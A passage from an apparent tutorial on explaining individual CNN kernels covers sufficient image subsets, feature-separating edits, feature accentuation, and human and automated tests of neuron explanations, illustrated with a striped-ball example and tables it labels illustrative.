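Whether we see this redundancy depends on how we compare the maps. If the two stripes activate different positions equally strongly, removing one leaves the highest value in the map unchanged. But the map as a whole changes, with a relative error of 0.71, so both stripes are necessary by the definition above. Redundancy can still occur within the receptive field of a single position, for instance where a max-pooling layer passes on only the larger of two earlier values.

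### Several minimal sufficient parts in one photograph

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a search that can find both stripes. It replaces pixels with their average value in the dataset and works backwards from the full image:

1. Replace the pixel whose loss lowers the score least, and repeat until no original pixels remain.
2. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the score reaches a threshold. The restored pixels are the first sufficient subset.
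3. Remove this subset for good and search the remaining pixels for another. Stop when they can no longer reach the threshold.

If the score is the maximum over several separate parts, each with just enough content to reach the threshold, the search returns each part as its own subset. If the score is the minimum over those parts, the search returns one subset containing all of them.

Classifiers can often identify a photograph from any one of several parts of it. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided photographs into a 7×7 grid of patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept 90% of a VGG network's confidence. For 80% of the photographs, ten patches (about a fifth of the area) or fewer were enough. Small sets were enough for more photographs when the removed patches were blurred rather than blacked out, perhaps because black patches create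 artificial edges.

They report an average of about two non-overlapping sets per photograph, or about five if sets may share one patch. However, their breakdown lists only one non-overlapping set for 79% of photographs and two for another 15%, which implies an average closer to 1.2 for non-overlapping sets.

Showing people several sets still helped in a user study where participants had to say which of two partly covered photographs would score higher. Those who saw a graph of several sufficient sets and their subsets got 8.6 out of 10 right, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for two kinds of heatmap.

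The number of sufficient parts depends heavily on how much of the original confidence a part must keep. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) searched 3,923 ImageNet photographs for non-overlapping parts that ResNet-50 would classify the same as the whole. They found at least two such parts in 92% of the photographs, but in 48% when a part also had to keep 90% of the original confidence.

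ResNet-50 classified one photograph of a tennis player as "tennis racket". Two parts of the image, each sufficient for that classification, contained some of the racket. A third sufficient part showed the player's shorts and gave a slightly higher confidence. Someone who stopped after finding one sufficient part could easily have missed the shorts.

A complete list is usually out of reach. For an image with *n* pixels, Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of minimal sufficient parts can be as high as

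$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

A classifier that checks whether at least half the pixels are green reaches this limit on an entirely green image, because any half of the pixels is enough. Even a 20-pixel image has 184,756 such parts.

A part of an image that is sufficient for a model may also mean nothing to people. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reported that less than 5% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image were enough, on average, for 99% confidence. On ImageNet, about 9% were enough for 90% confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, these pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. Four people who saw only 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images named the right class 19% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

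Two search methods found different subsets for the same kind of network, all of them valid. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18 with a different random start reached only 25.8% on them. A sufficient part is therefore specific to one network, and other parts may work equally well for that network. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) also reports that larger models tend to need fewer pixels.

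### From class labels to a feature map

These studies explain class decisions, which allow more change than a feature map does. A label can stay the same while its confidence changes considerably, but a map stops matching if its values become too high or too low. Kelly and Chockler found that about 4% of an image was enough to restore the label. Restoring the exact confidence with a part that was both sufficient and necessary took about 53% of the image, even though confidence is only a single number.

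In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) come closer to explaining a feature map by training a mask so that the masked photograph reproduces the original activations in several layers as well as the class scores. With these matching losses alone, the mask kept nearly the whole photograph, and it was small only when they also penalised its area. In one example, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels and the confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53, so the masked photograph preserved the label but not the original output.

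A single kernel should need less of the image than several whole layers do, and its receptive field sets an upper limit on how much. Suppose the ball activates a block 4 kernel at 60 positions that fit into an 8×8 area of its map. Their receptive fields together cover 148×148 pixels, or 44% of the photograph. Keeping this square preserves all 60 values exactly, whatever fills the rest of the photograph. But the fill must not activate the kernel anywhere else, because the map's zeros also have to match.

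Removing content can also raise a kernel's response. Making the left column of the edge kernel's patch black raises the response from 1.2 to 1.8, so that column is needed to reproduce the original response, even though it was lowering it. Hamblin and colleagues chose some of their maximally tense images so that the unit stayed just below zero. Removing an inhibiting part of such an image could switch the unit on. If the original map is zero everywhere, the relative error is undefined, so an absolute tolerance is needed instead.

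Adding content to a sufficient part can make it insufficient. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a few pixels of a photograph were enough to produce the label "ladybug". Adding no more than 20 other pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the full photograph was again labeled "ladybug". A kernel with negative weights can behave the same way.

### Edits that separate features in one region

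No mask can remove the orange and leave the stripes, because both occupy the same pixels. We have to edit the region instead:

| Edit | What it is meant to remove | Possible side effect on the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to greyscale | Colour | Stripes fade if they differ from the orange mainly in hue |
| Blur | Texture | The outline becomes softer |
| Scramble the phase | Outlines and the exact positions of stripes | Stripes break up into irregular patterns |
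| Change the outline | Round shape | Some of the surface moves or disappears |

Phase scrambling uses the Fourier transform, which describes a region as a sum of waves, each with its own strength and phase. Randomising the phases while keeping the strengths preserves the amount of each stripe width and direction, but destroys the arrangement that forms an outline. The random shifts should be the same for red, green and blue, or the colours will change too.

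Edits rarely remove only one feature. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 800 ImageNet photographs, scoring the original texture and shape as 1. Gaussian blur reduced texture to 0.35 but also reduced shape to 0.66. A bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail while largely preserving strong edges, reduced texture to 0.52 and shape to 0.80. The bilateral filter would be a poor choice for the ball, because the strong edges of dark stripes on orange would survive it.

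Burgert and colleagues also cut photographs into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which reduced the shape score to 0.18 but left the texture score at 1. A standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after shuffling, compared with 80% after the bilateral filter. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, contrary to an influential earlier claim that they rely on texture. Shuffling also creates new edges between the pieces, which may account for part of the drop. Shuffling is less suitable for a feature map because it moves the content, which changes the map even if the kernel responds only to texture. Changing the ball's outline in place avoids this problem.

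Two edits to the same feature can give opposite results. Converting any pixel to grey reduces the toy kernel's response to 0, which suggests that colour is necessary. But swapping red and blue turns the yellow (0.9, 1, 0.1) into a bluish green (0.1, 1, 0.9) and leaves the response at 1.0. Both results are correct because the kernel compares green with the sum of red and blue, which is only part of what "colour" covers.

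Features can also be redundant, like the two stripes. If either orange or stripes would be enough to produce the response, neither turning the ball grey nor removing its stripes will change it on its own, so the tests should also include a plain grey ball. Testing every combination of two colours, two textures and two outlines takes only eight images, including the original.

### Feature accentuation

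Someone has to think of a feature before they can test it by editing the image. *Feature Accentuation* instead uses gradient ascent to find changes to a photograph that strengthen the response, with a penalty on changes in an early layer. The search adjusts the strengths and phases of the waves that make up the image rather than separate pixels, which reduces fine noise. Each step averages the result over 16 random crops.

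The early layer matters because pixel distance hardly penalises faint patterns. An image with stripes of two slightly different greys differs from a uniform image of either grey in only half its pixels, so its distance from each is 71% of the distance between the two uniform images. People see the striped image as the odd one out, and early layers also represent it as very different. A pixel penalty therefore allows faint patterns across the background, while a penalty in an early layer largely confines the changes to relevant objects.

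The researchers tested whether the network processes accentuated images the way it processes photographs. They accentuated 1,751 photographs from 50 classes towards their own class, then correlated the activations of pairs of images in each layer. Images from ordinary activation maximisation correlated poorly with photographs of the class in most layers. Accentuated images correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another. Very strong penalties kept this correlation high in early layers but lowered it in later ones.

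This is good evidence that accentuated images activate the class score through much the same computation as photographs. It is weaker evidence about any one photograph because, according to the paper, an accentuated image can become more typical of its class by using pathways that are found in other images but may not have been active in the original.

The human experiment tested 50 hidden units. For each unit, the researchers selected a photograph crop that was among the 1,000 that activated it most strongly, out of 2.45 million, but whose activations in the layer were as different as possible from those of the strongest crop. Separate groups, 298 people in total, saw an accentuated version of the selected crop, the strongest crop, or no explanation. They then chose between two new crops that were about equally similar to the selected crop, only one of which activated the unit.

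Accentuated images had a small advantage on average, but results varied a lot between units. Accuracy was highest with accentuated images for 22 units, with no explanation for 17 and with the strongest crop for 14, including some ties.

The amount of change doesn't measure how much the original content mattered. Accentuation barely changes an image that already suits the feature, but it can completely change an unrelated one, like the iguana that acquired features of a school bus. With the toy kernel, a pure green pixel already gives the highest possible response, so accentuation doesn't change it, even though green is the whole reason for the response. A white pixel gives 0, but increasing the sum before ReLU without a penalty turns it pure green too.

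An ordinary heatmap is unsuitable for hiding such misleading changes because its colours are usually scaled to its own highest value, so even a picture of an iguana has a bright "school bus" region. The researchers instead compare each value with attributions from many photographs and hide changes where the value is below a chosen percentile. For a hidden kernel, the feature map itself can serve as the attribution. On the striped ball, this would hide changes to the table, but we still couldn't tell whether the stronger orange or the sharper stripes reflect what activated the kernel in the original image.

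### What matching images have in common

Zhuang and colleagues look for content that all their optimised images share, but the cause of the activation may not be visible as shared content. For the toy kernel, the pixels that give a response of 1.0 include dark green (0, 0.5, 0), yellow (0.9, 1, 0.1) and cyan (0, 1, 1). These pixels differ in colour but all satisfy 2*g* − *r* − *b* = 1, which is hard to discover by looking at them.

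Every match also has a green value of at least 0.5, because 2*g* = 1 + *r* + *b*. But white has a green value of 1 and gives no response, so a property that all matches share may not be enough to activate the kernel.

A small sample can make the matches look more alike than they are. Three quarters of the colours that give a response of 1.0 have a red value below 0.5. If we drew six of these colours at random, there would be an 18% chance that all six had low red, and we might wrongly conclude that a response of 1.0 requires low red. With 20 colours, the chance would be 0.3%.

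However, searches don't sample images at random. If an L1 penalty pulls every run towards dark green, adding runs won't change that, so more images help only if the search also produces variety.

Redundant content causes the opposite error, making needed content look unnecessary. If a response is the maximum over two stripes, one matching image may keep only the left stripe and another only the right. The two images then share neither stripe, although each image's response depends on the stripe it kept.

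Differences between matching images are more informative. If one match has no orange, the kernel can give this response without orange. But the orange may still have affected the response to the original photograph, because a search can change several things at once. For example, dark green matches the yellow pixel without any red, yet removing only the red from the yellow pixel would nearly double its response. The match doesn't show this effect because its green is also lower. Testing whether the ball's colour mattered therefore requires turning the ball grey in the original photograph and changing nothing else.

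## Checking an explanation by predicting the kernel's response

Turning the ball grey tests one prediction of the explanation "this kernel responds to orange". Many others follow from it, for example that the kernel should respond to an orange raincoat but not to a zebra. If such predictions hold for images that weren't used to develop the explanation, it probably describes the kernel and not just one photograph.

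### A test of "responds to orange"

1. Write down the explanation, and how strong a value has to be to count as a response.
2. Write down a simple rival that fits the original photograph equally well.
3. Choose new photographs and edits, and note in advance what follows from each explanation. Include images on which the explanations disagree, and images for which the kernel should stay silent.
4. Run the images through the network and record the responses.
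5. Count the right and wrong predictions. If you revise an explanation afterwards, test the new version on new images.

Suppose a block 4 kernel responds to the striped ball, and we want to compare "orange" with two rivals, "stripes" and "more red than blue". We measure the highest map value over the object and divide it by the highest value over the original ball. A result of at least 0.5 counts as active. The responses in this table are illustrative:

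| New image | "Orange" | "Stripes" | "More red than blue" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain orange ball | Active | Silent | Active | 0.90 |
| Orange raincoat | Active | Silent | Active | 0.80 |
| Grey ball, same stripes | Silent | Active | Silent | 0.10 |
| Zebra | Silent | Active | Silent | 0 |
| Red ball, same stripes | Silent | Active | Active | 0.85 |
| Yellow ball, same stripes | Silent | Active | Active | 0.70 |
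| Blue ball, same stripes | Silent | Active | Silent | 0 |
| Green lawn | Silent | Silent | Silent | 0 |

"Orange" gives six right predictions out of eight, "stripes" gives three, and "more red than blue" gives all eight. Coin flips would get at least six right 14% of the time, so a score of six is weak evidence on its own. The predictions of "orange" and "more red than blue" differ only for the red and yellow balls. Without those balls, both explanations would have a perfect score, and we would probably have kept the wrong one.

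A good test needs both the edited balls and ordinary photographs like those of the raincoat and the zebra. The edited balls change one feature at a time, so a failed prediction is easy to trace, but they may look unnatural. The photographs avoid that problem but differ from the ball in many ways. A stricter test would also predict how strongly the kernel responds. For example, if the response is proportional to red minus blue, mixing the orange with an equal part of grey should halve the response.

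### Scores that favour vague or narrow explanations

Counting correct predictions works for eight balanced images, but not for thousands of random photographs. If a kernel responds to 1% of the photographs, predicting that it never responds is correct 99% of the time.

Other common scores have less obvious faults. In a test that used only active images, "colourful object" would get full marks because it applies to all four in the table, even though it also applies to the blue ball and the lawn. "Orange" would get full marks in a test that used only orange images, although it misses the red and yellow balls. A fairer score divides the number of images that are active and fit the explanation by the number that are active, fit the explanation, or both. This gives 0.50 for "orange", 0.67 for "colourful object" and 1.00 for "more red than blue".

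*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 scores by taking explanations that fitted a unit well and changing the set of images each applied to, either removing half at random or adding random images to double the number. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five did so consistently, including the one above and the ordinary correlation between the explanation and the response. Correlation was also the best at picking out the right explanation for units whose function was already known.

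The most common test with human raters shows them only the images with the strongest responses, and it never detected the added images. Correlation also failed when half of the test images came from those with the strongest responses. People who test a kernel mainly on the images that activate it most strongly will therefore tend to accept explanations that are too broad.

### People as predictors

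Earlier studies asked people to predict the responses, usually after looking at images that activated the kernel strongly. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested kernels from many layers of GoogLeNet. Participants saw two new photographs, one that produced a very high response and one that produced a very low response, and picked the one they thought activated the kernel more strongly.

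Ten participants were right 82% of the time when they had synthetic images made by activation maximisation as references, and 92% of the time when they had photographs. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, people with experience of neural networks did no better than others. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

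But people can recognise a photograph that strongly activates a kernel without knowing which part of it matters. The same group therefore designed a harder task, which Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) describe in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet kernel and covered part of each with a 90×90-pixel square, filled with the average colour beneath it. They placed the square where it reduced the kernel's average response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the kernel more.

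The main experiment had 250 crowd workers, 50 for each kind of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- a mixture of both
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch
- no reference images

The workers had to pass five checks, including easy trials hidden among the real ones. The two first authors also answered every trial, to estimate the best that people could do.

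Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images, 66–67% with the other references, and 60% with no reference, so synthetic images had no substantial advantage over plain photographs. The two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. Without any reference images, always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area.

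People did very well on a few kernels, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were near chance on many others. They tended to do better when the two squares' effects differed more.

Even a perfect score on this task wouldn't show whether a kernel responds to the ball's orange color or its stripes, because the square covers both.

### Why the studies disagree

A later study, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023), gave a more favourable result for synthetic images. It introduced MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in an image at its average in natural photographs and optimises only the phases. This prevents the fine noise that otherwise fills synthetic images for deep networks.

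In a study of MACO images, 174 people did the same occlusion task with units from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They chose correctly more often with MACO images than with images from the older method that Zimmermann and Borowski had tested. The older method's images did not improve accuracy significantly compared with showing no images.

Several differences could explain why the results vary:

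- **The task.** Borowski and colleagues used two different photographs with extreme responses, which are easier to tell apart than two copies of one photograph.
- **The units.** Fel and colleagues tested class scores, which usually correspond to objects that people can name. The other two studies tested hidden kernels, many of which have no obvious name.
- **The images.** The older method was developed on GoogLeNet and produces noisier images for deeper networks, which leaves more room for improvement.

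Fel and colleagues had no group that saw photographs, so their experiment doesn't show that MACO images are better than photographs. The small advantage of accentuated images over strongly activating photographs came from a different task, in which participants chose between two similar crops.

Some of the accuracy in the easier task also comes from elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated that task but replaced each unit's strongest images with images from the middle of its activation range. The mid-range images carry almost no information about what activates the unit, but people could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakest images. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

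Subtracting the scores people achieved with uninformative references can change how networks rank. An earlier study had put ResNet-50 ahead of that transformer, 83% to 80%. After the subtraction, the transformer is ahead, with 26 points to ResNet-50's 23.

Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two images with a click. People saw images that activated a feature, with heatmaps, and clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new photograph. The features came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activations as many features, of which only a few are active at once. On a scale where chance is 50, six vision transformers scored from 71 to 86. DINOv2 scored lowest, although people felt most confident when they described its features, so confidence is evidently a poor guide to how well people can predict where a feature will activate.

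The heatmaps that decided where a click should have been are themselves attributions. For a single kernel, one can use the feature map instead.

### What a maximum reveals about other images

All these tests of synthetic images assume that we can learn about ordinary images from one that produces an extreme response. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives an experiment and a proof as reasons to doubt this assumption.

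The experiment compared how photographs and synthetic images, made by maximising GoogLeNet's class scores, activated each layer. Similarity was scaled so that two photographs of the same class average 1 and two photographs of different classes average 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same class was close to 0, so a synthetic crocodile was about as similar to photographs of crocodiles as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

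A convincing synthetic image can exist for a kernel that photographs never activate. In ResNet-50, 156 kernels (0.69%) gave a map of zeros for every ImageNet training photograph. Images that maximised five of these kernels looked like the same kind of image as those for five working kernels. Someone who controls a network can also alter it to make its synthetic images misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs.

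The proof concerns what one can predict from the images with the highest and lowest responses. Two functions of a number *x* between 0 and 1 can both have their minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and their maximum of 1 at *x* = 1. One might stay near 0 until *x* = 0.9 and then climb steeply, while the other climbs steeply to almost 1 by *x* = 0.1 and then levels off. Someone who knows only the two extremes can't tell which function they have, so they can't predict whether its value at *x* = 0.5 is close to 0 or close to 1.

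Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Let *D* be any way of predicting responses from the two extreme images and their values. For every function *f* there is another, *f*′, with the same extremes and

$$\max_x\,|f'(x)-D(x)|\;\ge\;\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

Always guessing the midpoint guarantees an error no larger than this, so knowing the extreme images doesn't improve the guarantee. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even if one knows that the function only rises. A strict enough limit on how fast the response can change does improve the guarantee. Like the impossibility theorems for attribution, this result describes the worst case. The human studies show that people can predict some real kernels' responses quite well from extreme images. In a poster on the same work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend such images for forming hypotheses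 but not for confirming them.

Matching images are also synthetic, but they depend less on extrapolation. Each is direct evidence that other content can produce the kernel's response to a real photograph. The proof's reasoning still applies to untested images. Twenty matches establish the kernel's response to only those twenty images, and the kernel could respond differently to an edited photograph that lies between them.

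The experiment raises more concern about matching images, because an image that matches the photograph in block 4 may activate very different kernels in blocks 1 to 3. Correlating the two images' activations in each earlier layer can check for this. If the match correlates no better with the photograph than an unrelated one does, it shows what the kernel tolerates but is poor evidence of how the original content activated it. Starting from the photograph and penalising changes in an early layer, as feature accentuation does, should reduce the problem.

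### Automated scoring since 2025

Programs can now write and score explanations for thousands of units, but the results depend heavily on the scoring method. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used correlation across the full range of responses. For 100 random kernels in the last block of ResNet-50, crowd workers marked which photographs contained the feature named in an explanation.

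The best method reached an average correlation of only 0.18 when the workers labelled the images, and 0.24 when they were replaced by SigLIP, a model that judges how well a text fits an image. Even at 0.24, a typical one-concept explanation accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in a kernel's response (0.24² ≈ 0.06). The workers mislabelled about 13% of images in a trial run, and such errors lower the 0.18 somewhat.

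Two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. One of them, MAIA, lets the model run its own experiments with new or edited images, but it scored only 0.12 with the crowd workers. The researchers suspect that such methods produce overly specific descriptions because they focus on the strongest responses. The best method fitted its explanations to both weak and strong responses. Letting it combine several weighted concepts raised its automated score from 0.24 to at least 0.29.

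Images that resemble the activating ones but don't strongly activate the unit can help improve explanations. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) paired each strongly activating photograph with the most similar one that left the unit below its average response. For one feature, nearly all the top photographs showed a spider on a web, and other methods labelled it "spider". The paired photographs contained spiders and insects but no webs, so the new method chose "spider web". Generated images of webs activated the feature much more strongly.

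The method can also subtract too much. For an elephant feature, the look-alikes were other animals from the same habitat, and the label became "elephant tree", which is a plant.

Averaged over two ResNets and two sets of sparse-autoencoder features, units responded more strongly to a generated image of the labelled concept than to a random photograph about 90% of the time. But the correlation between the labels and the units' responses to real photographs was only about 0.26. The correlation is the better guide to how much the labels explain, because the first measure, a ranking score, is one of those that failed to penalise overly broad explanations.

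Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the highest success rate in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. Their program generates images from each proposed concept and counts how many raise the unit's response above the threshold for the top 1% of its responses to photographs. For one unit in ResNet-18, 98% of the images generated from "curly dense coat" passed this threshold, compared with 26% for "small round beards", although both descriptions came from the photographs that activated the unit most. For units near the end of ResNet-50, the average success rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best rival method.

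However, the program discards concepts that score below the initial average and then recalculates the average. Without this verification step it reached 73%, which is a fairer comparison with 58%. All of these percentages also come from images that contain the concept, so they don't show whether the kernel responds to other things. For example, "orange" could score highly for a kernel that also responds to red and yellow.

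Some programs make predictions from captions instead of the images themselves. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), one language model writes an explanation from captions of image patches, then uses it to predict activations. If a caption leaves out the colour of a ball, the model can't detect that colour affects the activation. Using the same model for both steps may also hide mistakes, because it is likely to misread a caption the same way twice.

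### What to report about a kernel

A reader can judge an explanation only if the report on the kernel includes the settings of the search and the predictions that failed. For the orange kernel, the entries could look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Layer | VGG-16, last layer of block 4, kernel 217, after ReLU |
| What was held fixed | The whole 28×28 map, not just its highest value |
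| Tolerance | Relative error of at most 0.1 |
| Prior and starting images | Smoothness penalty and its weight; ten runs from noise, ten from other photographs |
| Number of runs | 20, of which 17 reached the tolerance |
| Spread of the matching images | Pixel distance of 31 between the closest two and 74 on average; ball colours from red to yellow |
| Failed predictions | "Orange" was wrong for the red ball (0.85) and the yellow ball (0.70) |

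The reported spread should include the closest pair, because an average can hide near-copies. The report should also include the three unsuccessful runs. If the explanation later changes to "more red than blue", the report should keep the two failures and add the new images used to test the revision.
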